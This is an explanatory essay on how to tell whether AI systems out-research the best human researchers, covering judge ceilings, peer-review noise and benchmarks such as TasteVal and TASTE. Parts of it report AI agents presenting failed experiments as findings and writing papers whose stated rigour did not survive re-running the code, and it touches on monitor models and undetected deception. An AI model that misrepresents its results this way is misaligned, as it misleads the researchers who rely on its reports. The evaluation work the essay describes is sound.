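# How to tell when AI systems do research better than the best human researchers

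## What the claim says and why it is hard to check

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. Forecasters and AI companies are watching for the point when one does this work better than any person could, because such a system could speed up the development of its successors. Some public statements suggest that this point is near or already past. On 2 November 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI had been "mostly not as smart as our smartest scientist" at the start of the year, "and now it's mostly smarter than them".

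Little evidence came with the remark. The wire story in The Express Tribune, *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026), quotes it in full along with a companion claim about white-collar work, but gives no test or data for either. Gnana's account, *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026), mentions one relevant result, a claim that 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) solved a Millennium Prize problem in about four days. Gnana added that independent verification was not immediately possible. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. This one concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026),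 describes the result more exactly as a finite-time blowup proof for the forced version of the problem, meaning an argument that a smooth flow, pushed by an outside force, can break down within a finite time.

If the proof is right, it is strong evidence of one ability, but it leaves most of Altman's sentence untested. Mathematicians had picked the problem decades earlier, so the proof doesn't show whether the agents can choose what to work on. Ten thousand agents running for four days add up to about 110 years of agent time, which makes it hard to say how good any one agent's ideas were. "Mostly smarter" also doesn't specify which tasks, which scientists or by what margin. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, is openly scornful, and recalls that OpenAI was widely mocked for advertising GPT-5 in 2025 as having PhD-level intelligence. Later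 in November, Noam Brown of OpenAI made the more careful claim that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes Brown and more or less accepts the point about intelligence, but complains that the same model, which solves extremely hard problems, is bad at working out what its user wanted it to do.

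### Four things that "better" can mean

It is easier to test whether a system can do a job than whether it is "smart", because one can list what the job involves and see who does it. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, define a superhuman AI researcher as a system that matches the best human in the field at the whole job, works faster, and uses little enough computing power for its owner to run many copies at once. Using 5% of its computing power, the company that owns the system must be able to run thirty times as many copies as it has human researchers, and each copy must finish tasks thirty times as fast as the best of those researchers would. The system must also be able to stand in for other top researchers whose skills differ from the best one's. Their next milestone is the superintelligent AI researcher. Measured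 in doublings of skill, its lead over a superhuman AI researcher is twice the superhuman one's lead over an automated copy of the company's median researcher.

On this definition, the system's work only has to match the quality of the best human's, and the system is superhuman in speed and number. Altman's sentence is about quality. People who argue over whether AI has "passed" human researchers are often arguing about different claims, of which there are at least four. A system can be faster at the same task, cheaper, better per idea (its typical proposal is worth more than the best human's typical proposal), or better at every part of the job, from picking the problem to reading the results. Speed and cost are easy to measure, but quality is harder.

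An AI system can be faster and cheaper than the best human researcher and still have much worse ideas. Suppose a laboratory wants to cut the memory that its language model needs. Its best researcher proposes four experiments a month, and one of them works. An AI system proposes 400 a month for a tenth of her salary, and four of them work. The system is a hundred times faster and far cheaper, even per success, but only one in a hundred of its ideas succeeds, against one in four of hers. Whether this matters to the laboratory depends on how much computing the experiments need and how much it has. If each experiment takes ten hours on one chip, she uses 40 chip-hours per success and the system uses 1,000. If the laboratory has plenty of chips, it gets four improvements a month from the system instead of one from her, and may well prefer the system. If it has only 40 chip-hours a month, she still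 produces one improvement a month, but the laboratory can test only four of the system's 400 proposals and gets an improvement from it about once every two years.

Forecasters who model AI research tend to think that laboratories are heading for a shortage of chips for experiments. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which the AI Futures Project published after *AI 2027*, this shortage makes further gains in automated coding matter less and less. Progress then depends mostly on how informative each experiment is. If that is right, "better per idea" is the claim that matters most, and it is also the one that measurements of speed and cost can't settle.

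Measurements already show this distinction. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI models with human experts on AI research tasks, reports separately how much compute a model needs to reach the expert's score, how good its final result is, and how much the run costs. Among the models tested, compute efficiency has recently improved much faster than the quality of the final result. People could therefore cite the paper accurately either to announce a breakthrough or to play it down.

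### The parts of the job and research taste

The memory problem also shows what a researcher does. The researcher first decides that memory is worth a month's work that could have gone to speed or accuracy. They then design an experiment, choosing which change to try, how small a model to try it on, and what to compare it against. They write the code, run it and fix what breaks. Finally, they interpret the result, asking whether memory use fell because of the change or because of a bug, whether it would fall again on a second run, and whether the reduction would hold on a model a thousand times larger.

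Jaffe and Sherburn divide research into implementation, which is coding and running experiments, and research taste, which is the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. Kokotajlo and Lifland make nearly the same distinction, between experiment implementation and experiment selection. In this literature, "taste" means a skill rather than a preference, and a person with more of it makes more progress with the same number of experiments. TasteVal measures only experimental taste, the part of research taste that is still needed when someone else has supplied the problem.

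How much research taste varies among people is uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, and Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 to experiment selection. So even the standard an AI system has to match, that of the best human researcher, rests on a few informed guesses about colleagues.

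Four stages is a coarse division. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working. It is modelled on O\*NET, the US database that breaks occupations into tasks. Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement, but concedes that the ratings are "quite subjective". The list is still useful for reading claims, because it shows how much of the job a given success leaves out. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small language model, which existing benchmarks cover, with coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success or failure.

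Such a list is hard to use as a test because AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present human research, which would make some of the tasks unnecessary. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo of key takeaways, which copies of one system may not need to do for each other. A system could therefore outperform every human laboratory while scoring zero on some of the tasks, so "better at every part of the job" is a stricter condition than a takeover of AI research would require.

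The parts also differ in how easy they are to score. Code can be checked against test cases, but Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that it is far harder to evaluate whether research contributes substantially to its field. They give this as a reason why AI systems may become superhuman at coding well before they become superhuman at research, since developers train systems on tasks they can score. A shortage of ground truth, meaning results that measurement or proof settles without relying on opinion, slows the arrival of a superhuman researcher and also makes that arrival hard to notice.

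### What chess had that research lacks

When there is no ground truth, evaluators usually rely on a judge instead. A judge can grade work reliably only up to some level of quality, the judge's ceiling, and can't tell better work from worse above it. No human panel has a higher ceiling than the best human researchers. The claim is that the system's work matches or exceeds the level of those same researchers, so it may be too good for any human panel to grade reliably.

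Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* illustrates the problem with chess. Suppose it is 1970 and someone wants to measure the progress of chess programs. One of them, Mac Hack VI, wins some tournaments but is no match for a grandmaster, a player of the game's top rank. Grandmasters can grade the programs' moves, and for decades the grades match how strong the programs are. According to the chronology in *Chess and Informatics*, programs began to beat club players in the 1960s, HiTech beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker in a match in 1988, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Around that time, Manheim writes, the grading would have stopped working, because the moves that grandmasters play are not always the moves that win. A decade later the engines were all stronger than the best humans, and a grandmaster's grades would no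 longer have measured their strength at all.

Chess engines could play each other, and the results gave a ranking that didn't depend on human skill. Manheim says we know from such games that chess programs became wildly better than the best humans only about ten years after Deep Blue. A grandmaster playing against a program could not necessarily have told whether it was slightly better or vastly better.

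Once a system passes the ceiling, its scores can become reversed as well as blurred, with better work scoring lower. One of Manheim's other examples is a system that finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. This counts as an error against the doctors' labels, so the system's score falls as its diagnosis improves. Only someone who followed up the patients a year later would find out that the system was right. The research equivalent would be a proposal that the best people in the field reject as pointless but that would have worked. Since most rejected proposals are never carried out, there may be no later result to show that the reviewers were wrong.

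The argument has limits. Recognising good work is often easier than producing it. Many mathematicians can check a proof they could never have found, so a judge may be able to assess work well beyond their own ability. The difficulty also depends on the milestone. To identify a superhuman AI researcher as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it, a judge has to recognise work as good as the best human's, which the best humans can probably do in areas close to their own work. That ability may not extend to judging how far a system has surpassed them, and Altman's phrase "smarter than them" already suggests a system beyond their level.

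Chess also shows that one can be confident that a player is stronger without being able to predict its moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this point in his essays on what he calls Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue as its example. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves, so its programmers had to give up predicting them to build a player stronger than themselves. They still knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as an observer grows more confident in a program's strength, they become more sure of how the game will end and less sure of the next move.

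In research, then, a puzzling proposal is not evidence for or against a system. Confidence has to come from outcomes, which are easy to judge in chess. The rules determine who has won, and a beginner can recognize a checkmate he could never have planned. The result comes within hours, both players start from the same position, and engines can play thousands of games.

Some kinds of research come close to this. A mathematical proof is right or wrong regardless of opinion, and a program such as Lean can check every step once somebody has translated the proof into its language. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them in that form. Manheim expects that people will notice when AI becomes superhuman in mathematics. Many experiments in AI research also produce a number, such as a model's error on data it wasn't trained on. There is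 no comparable test for how well a researcher chooses problems. The value of a choice may take years to appear, and nobody goes back to find out what the laboratory would have achieved by spending the month on something else. Researchers' results also don't defeat each other the way moves in chess do.

Researchers have proposed or tried several substitutes for the game. Experts can grade the work as long as they can tell good from better. People and AI systems can compete on tasks with a measured score, or forecast the results of experiments before anyone runs them. A system can also build up a record of findings that hold up. Other proposals are to have AI systems judge one another, or to infer research ability from how fast AI is improving.

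## Grading by human experts and where it stops working

The most familiar substitute is to ask experts how good the work is. Researchers already do this with AI-written science. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) used structured expert review to assess three studies of human cognition that a group of AI agents had designed, analysed and written up, because no objective test of a scientific manuscript existed. Conferences and journals already use peer review to decide which human papers to accept, so other scientists know roughly what such a grade means.

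### How a blind grading works

A laboratory that wants to know whether its AI system writes better papers than its own researchers first needs two comparable sets of papers, on the same topics and from the same months. Matching how much work each side discarded is harder. People mostly publish the projects that worked, so if the laboratory compares published human papers with everything the system wrote, the system will look worse than it is. If it picks the system's best fifty papers out of a thousand, the system will look better than it is. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, see the same problem in sending AI-written papers to conferences. Such papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances.

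The laboratory then hides who wrote each paper, since reviewers may mark a paper up or down just because a machine wrote it. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), reviewers for an AI conference in April 2025 accepted three of the four papers by "Carl" without knowing that Carl was an AI system, though people had contributed to the papers to varying degrees. But hiding the author can make mistakes harder to catch. Peter Jansen, who designs tests of AI research, explains in the University of Arizona's *How Well Does AI Conduct Research?* (2025) that reviewers assume a trained author won't make stupid mistakes. An AI system may do the expert parts well but get a simple step wrong where reviewers don't think to look.

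Reviewers also need a rubric, a list of qualities to score separately. AI conferences typically ask for scores on soundness, clarity, significance and originality, plus an overall mark. Without a rubric, one reviewer may mark a paper down for bad writing while another rewards a clever idea, and their scores won't be comparable. Several reviewers score each paper independently, and the laboratory averages their marks.

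Finally, the laboratory checks how often the reviewers agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two reviewers who each accept a quarter of all papers at random will still agree on 62.5% of them, mostly because both reject so many. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement above chance divided by the largest possible agreement above chance. It is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If two reviewers with the same acceptance rate agreed on 70% of papers, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.2, which is poor.

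### How much reviewers disagree about human work

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, have twice measured how much their decisions depend on who reviews the papers. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewers into two committees and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Two committees accepting a quarter of papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.3. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Kirgis and colleagues summarise the two experiments as showing that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again, and that half of the variation in review scores was subjective.

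In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence looked up what had happened to the 2014 papers. Among the rejected papers, most of which came out elsewhere, those with higher scores were later cited more. Among the accepted papers, scores had no relation to later citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting the best ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers are more alike than rejected ones, which would weaken any correlation. Still, the results are what one would expect if reviewers could tell good from bad up to a certain level but not much beyond it.

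### A small model of the judge's ceiling

Adding reviewers reduces noise, but it doesn't raise a ceiling. Let q be the true quality of a paper, c the judge's ceiling, and e a random error that averages zero. The judge's score is then

score = min(q, c) + e

where min(q, c) means whichever of q and c is smaller. Below the ceiling the score follows quality, with some error. Above it the score is c plus the error, however good the paper is.

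Suppose reviewers' scores have a ceiling of 7, the quality of the best human papers, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If two papers have quality 5 and 6, a single reviewer will rank them correctly about 76% of the time, and the average of five reviewers will do so about 94% of the time. Now suppose one AI paper is slightly better than the best human work, at 7.5, and another is much better, at 12. Both have an expected score of 7, so one reviewer or the average of five will pick the better paper only half the time. Even five hundred reviewers would only establish more precisely that both papers get a 7. The best human paper also gets a 7, so the laboratory would report a three-way tie.

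Real reviewers have different ceilings, which helps a little. Suppose three reviewers have ceilings of 6, 7 and 8. The paper of quality 12 then averages 7, and the paper of quality 7.5 averages 6.83. The papers differ by 4.5 points in quality but only 0.17 in average score, so the panel would rank them correctly only about 58% of the time. Only the reviewer with the highest ceiling can see any difference, and averaging dilutes that reviewer's opinion.

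In this model, blind grading can still identify a superhuman AI researcher if the judges' ceilings reach the level of the best human's work, since the AI's work only has to match that level.

### Correct work that looks wrong

The flat line is the optimistic case, because it assumes that reviewers give full marks to work they can't fully appreciate. They may instead mark it down because it leaves out what they consider important or uses methods they don't trust. If they take off 0.3 points for every point of quality above their ceiling, the paper at 12 gets 5.5, the same score as a human paper of quality 5.5 and well below the 6.85 that the barely superhuman paper gets.

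Experts sometimes mark down unfamiliar work by humans too. Reviewers for the 2013 ICLR conference rejected the paper that introduced word2vec, a method of representing words as lists of numbers. The paper became one of the most cited in the field. Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, asked 142 researchers to evaluate 150 medical research proposals. The researchers gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals. But most strange proposals are probably strange because they're bad, so a reviewer who marks them all down will be right most of the time.

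That makes it hard to interpret a result in *IdeaTaste* (2026). The paper gave six language models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with what human researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as people but rarely the same concrete plans. Experts then graded a selection without knowing the source. The AI proposals scored below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Proposals whose ideas no human paper shared scored worst. The paper concludes that these ideas are weaker directions rather than opportunities that people overlooked. I expect that is mostly right for 2026 models, but experts who couldn't recognise a good unfamiliar idea would have given the same scores, and nobody has carried out the unshared ideas to find out.

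A research idea that experts rate highly may get a lower rating once someone carries it out. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes tests of models from 2024 and 2025 in which judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, though less feasible. When experts carried out the ideas, the advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher.

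### What recent gradings of AI research found

The largest recent comparison covers 936 AI agents that 35 human-run laboratories ran for twelve weeks. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, identifies the preprint as *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, people provided the hardware, budgets and research topics but weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments, reviewed one another and wrote 936 studies. Most experiments trained or examined fairly small language models, so that anyone could check a result by running the code.

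Times Higher Education reports that the agents' papers scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour, clarity and keeping claims within the evidence, but lower on novelty and significance. By the authors' count, 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the average scores on a ten-point scale. The agents averaged 9.02 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for people, and 7.05 for novelty, compared with 7.45.

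But the blind graders were two AI models, which read 202 of the agents' papers alongside comparable human ones. The study therefore follows the design of expert grading but replaces the experts, and a later section discusses how far AI judges can be trusted. The average novelty scores they gave the two groups also differ by only 0.4 points, which seems small if people really introduced new concepts more than four times as often as the agents.

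A more basic problem is that when judges only read a paper, their scores for rigour partly measure how rigorous it sounds. According to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese report on the study, when reviewers checked important criticisms by re-running the code against the data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. Those papers had already drawn serious criticism, so the rate for all 936 is probably lower.

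This comparison could easily have missed any agents that were far ahead of human researchers. Someone had to decide whether each paper contained a new concept, and an important idea that looked like a small variation on an existing benchmark would have counted as incremental. The comparison was also with recent preprints, which are mostly by ordinary researchers, so even a clear win on every measure would not have shown that the agents were better than the best human researchers.

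The finding that AI ideas are less varied has some support that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of quality. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured how far apart ideas lie within a research area. The AI-generated ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers, and the pattern held in 11 of 12 broad scientific fields, all but mathematics. A measure like this has no ceiling, but it doesn't measure the ideas' value, so a system that went straight to the best idea in every area would also look narrow.

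Kirgis and colleagues chose graders who knew the questions very well. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the human papers then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

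Both papers failed, with confident graders giving the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents had handled all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they dropped these hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and presented the failures as findings. One grader, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no usable signal existed after trying a few without success. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Twelve of the collaborators had forecast the chance of a weak accept or better beforehand, and their median estimate was 30%.

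The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. If an agent had found a better but very different one, they might have rejected it. I don't think this happened here, because anyone trained in the field could see the faults they named, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from six failed attempts. Two papers are a small sample, though, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. The method would also be much weaker at confirming a success, since a strong accept would only show that an agent's paper is as good as good conference papers.

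In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

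At first, when one researcher preferred proposal A to proposal B, other researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from somebody misreading the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and capped how often any one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, each labelled with the preferred proposal, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance.

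The time limit may explain some of the noise. The researchers had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Near-chance agreement could also mean that the proposals were about equally good, or that some were much better and the researchers couldn't tell which. Agreement statistics alone can't show which explanation is right.

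A model with better judgement than the researchers would not necessarily score high on TASTE. Suppose the researchers' labels are correct for 80 of 100 pairs. A model that always recognises the better proposal would score 80, while a model that only predicts what these researchers like, mistakes included, could score 100. The scoring scale also stops at 5, which means that a proposal is comparable to one from a full-time AI safety researcher, so a better proposal could not score higher. These limits don't undermine the finding that today's models trail the researchers, but they will make TASTE less informative as models catch up.

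### Is checking easier than producing?

How much the ceiling matters depends on how well people can judge work they couldn't have done themselves. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 LessWrong post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that people are too optimistic about this. Many take their intuition from computer science, where checking a password or the solution to an equation is much easier than finding one. But computer scientists group such problems together, in a class called NP, precisely because their solutions are easy to check, so these examples are little evidence that checking is easier than producing in general.

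His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can do this, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can check, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who used to work at OpenAI, replied in the comments that the intuition comes from ordinary life. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it, and a user can tell that a piece of software is useful without being able to program. He thought the counterexample showed only that borderline cases can be hard to judge. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six feet tall. Making one is easy, because you can pile up twelve feet of sand, but deciding whether a pile barely over six feet counts is very hard. People can still order piles of sand, because they can reject a borderline pile and ask for a taller one.

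I think Christiano is right about work where a success produces something others can test. A reviewer can time a program that is supposed to be twice as fast, and software can check a formal proof line by line. He is also right about much fault-finding. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment got reviews from AI tools that raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but they still couldn't write a paper that addressed them. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it, but they note that both papers were bad, so the AI reviewers may simply reject everything.

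Wentworth's argument applies better to claims that a reader can't test directly. Earlier in 2022 he wrote about single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow hot air out of the window and so draw warm outside air into the rest of the house. Buyers gave them excellent ratings on Amazon because they could feel the cold air in front of the machine and didn't notice the warm air coming in elsewhere. A reviewer who reads a paper without running its code may similarly miss a bug that reverses the result.

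It is harder still to check a claim that something is absent, for instance that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive its users. One example of deception would refute the claim, but a reviewer who looks for a week and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is honest or the search was poor. A longer list of passed tests doesn't help much, because it doesn't show what the tests missed. Choices about what to work on are also hard to judge. Opus 4.6 could write 135 plausible safety proposals, and ten professional safety researchers could hardly agree on which were better.

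## Contests with measured results

On some research problems, a measurement can show whether a person or an AI system did better. Both get the same problem, budget and tools. When the budget runs out, the judge compares, for example, the errors of the models they trained or the running times of their programs. The judge's own ability doesn't limit the comparison, because nobody has to understand the winning method.

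Somebody has to pick the problem and the measurement before a contest starts, so a contest can't test how well a researcher chooses problems. Contests also only suit problems where progress shows up fairly quickly as a number.

### How TasteVal separates ideas from coding

An AI system that wins an ordinary contest may have had better ideas than the person, or it may only have written code faster and tried more things. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal (October 2026) to distinguish these explanations. The contestant, a person or a model, plays the Researcher, who describes experiments in ordinary language and never writes or runs the code. A separate AI agent, the Coder, runs the experiments and reports the results. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, and it isn't told whether a person or a model is giving the instructions.

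This only works if the Coder adds no ideas of its own. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed and explains what was missing. One monitoring model screens the descriptions before the Coder sees them, and another rejects any report in which the Coder interprets a result or suggests a next step.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can learn the answers from the internet, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. In that task, the Researcher has about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the model's average error in predicting clean text, with all nine languages counting equally. The raw text has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher must decide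 how many times to repeat the Zulu, as well as how to remove spam and cookie notices and how to order the text.

A run ends when the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI research, or when 120 hours have passed. Only the hours in which the chip is busy count towards the 40, so the Researcher can think without using them up. After each submission the Researcher sees a score on one set of data, but the final result comes from a second set whose scores stay hidden.

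Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience in the subject of their task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before starting, and none was allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two people attempted each task, with an average of three. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline. The 20 models got six runs per task.

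### From chip hours to a multiplier

Suppose that on one task the expert baseline finishes its 40 hours with a score of 1, while a model finishes with 1.5 and had already passed 1 after 20 hours. TasteVal compares the two runs at the lower of their final scores, which here is 1. The expert needed 40 hours to get there and the model needed 20, so the model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If s stands for the lower final score, then

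compute multiplier = (expert's hours to reach s) / (model's hours to reach s)

The formula also works when the model loses to the expert. If the model finishes its 40 hours with a score that the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn interpret a multiplier of 2 as twice the experimental taste, because a laboratory with such a researcher would get the same result in half the time on the same chip. They average across runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a task on which the model is twice as efficient as the expert cancels one on which it is half as efficient.

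The comparison stops working when the model and the expert are far apart. Every model that finishes below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier on that task, however bad it is. A model that finishes far above the expert gets credit only for how early it passed the expert's final score, not for how far it went afterwards. TasteVal therefore uses three references (GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5.0) and compares each model with the reference closest to it in release date.

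Jaffe and Sherburn express every multiplier relative to the human experts by using models that can be measured against two neighbouring references. Suppose such a model has a multiplier of 0.9 against the experts and 0.6 against Opus 5.0. Then Opus 5.0 is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, times as efficient as the experts. A newer model that needs half as much compute as Opus 5.0 has a multiplier of 2 × 1.5, or 3, against the experts.

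The scores of the newest models thus depend on a conversion as well as a contest. The conversion assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score level, and the ratio varied up to ninefold between tasks. The growth rate seems more robust than the individual scores, since the recent doubling time hardly changed when Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model directly with the experts.

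### What the models achieved

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest compute multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was the only model in the standard set-up whose entire interval was above 1, the expert baseline. Fable 5.1 scored 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, but their intervals start at about 0.75, so either could be worse than the baseline. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 0.07. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. Before that, it took 14 months to double.

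The quality of the final result has grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14. The multiplier can grow faster than quality because progress slows during a run. If an expert reaches 0.95 after 20 hours and 1 after 40, a model that finishes at 0.95 has a multiplier of 20/40, or 0.5, and one that finishes at 1 has a multiplier of 1, so a 5% better result doubles the multiplier.

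Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models in conditions closer to ordinary research, where nobody supplies a reliable score. On four of the tasks they withheld the metric and the validation data, so the model had to judge its own progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts had the metric and validation data, and would presumably have done worse without them too. So the drop reflects how much the models depend on a clear signal, and doesn't show that people would have beaten them without one.

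The models also won without inventing much. An AI classifier with web access sorted 540 of their submissions into four classes by how new the method was: tuning a standard recipe, combining published parts, modifying published parts, or inventing a part that doesn't exist in the literature. It put none in the last class, and none of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs belonged there. The human submissions included no inventions either. Of these, 20% tuned a standard recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified them. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or good scores on these tasks may not require it. Either way, the contest can't show whether a model would match people at finding new ideas.

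People still seemed better at deciding whether a result was real. In the strongest human runs, they first measured how much the score varied with the random seed alone, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

### How strong is the human side?

Opus 5.5 beat a baseline made from the best of about three attempts per task. We can estimate how far that baseline is from the best researcher in the world by assuming that skill is normally distributed and calculating the expected skill of the best of n randomly chosen people.

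The better of two people drawn at random from a normal population is on average only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, a level that roughly 29% of the population exceeds. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average of two random draws is, on average, the population mean, so the better person's expected lead over the mean is half the expected distance. The difference between two draws is also normal, with a standard deviation √2 times that of a single draw, and the average size of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Half the expected distance is therefore 1.41 × 0.80 / 2, or 0.56 standard deviations. The best of three people is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand about 3.2.

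How much this matters depends on how much skill varies. Kokotajlo and Lifland's informants estimated that a company's best researcher is 3.25 times better than its median researcher at selecting experiments. If that is right for a company with a thousand researchers, and skill is log-normally distributed, then each standard deviation multiplies skill by about 1.44, and the best of three people is about 1.36 times better than the median. The company's best researcher would then be 3.25/1.36, or about 2.4, times better than the best of three, compared with Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30.

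That calculation rests on eight guesses, so it is too weak to show that Opus 5.5 and the best human are level. It does suggest that an AI system would need to score about 2.3 against this baseline to match the best person at a large company, and well above that to be clearly ahead. If research skill has a longer tail than the normal curve, as many people believe, matching the best person would take an even higher score.

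Jaffe and Sherburn computed the published interval by resampling the tasks and the model runs while holding the human results fixed, so it accounts for the chance that the models were lucky but not the chance that a different group of experts would have done better.

The set-up may also have made the human baseline too strong or too weak. The recruits came from leading laboratories, so they were probably better than the average researcher. The human score was the best of three attempts, which partly reflects luck, while each model's score was the average of its six runs. On the other hand, the monitor rejected 5.6 of the experts' experiments per run and only 0.5 of Opus 5.5's. Three quarters of the rejections were for vague descriptions, and they became much rarer as people got used to the format. Rejected experiments used no chip time, but the experts were learning an unfamiliar way of working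 during the test.

The contest doesn't test large-scale work or the choice of problem, and recruiting more people wouldn't change that. Jaffe and Sherburn list both gaps among their limitations, and the definition of a superhuman AI researcher covers both skills. In the contest, all the experiments run one after another on one chip. An AI company runs many at once on clusters of thousands of chips, and has to judge whether something that helps a small model will still help a large one.

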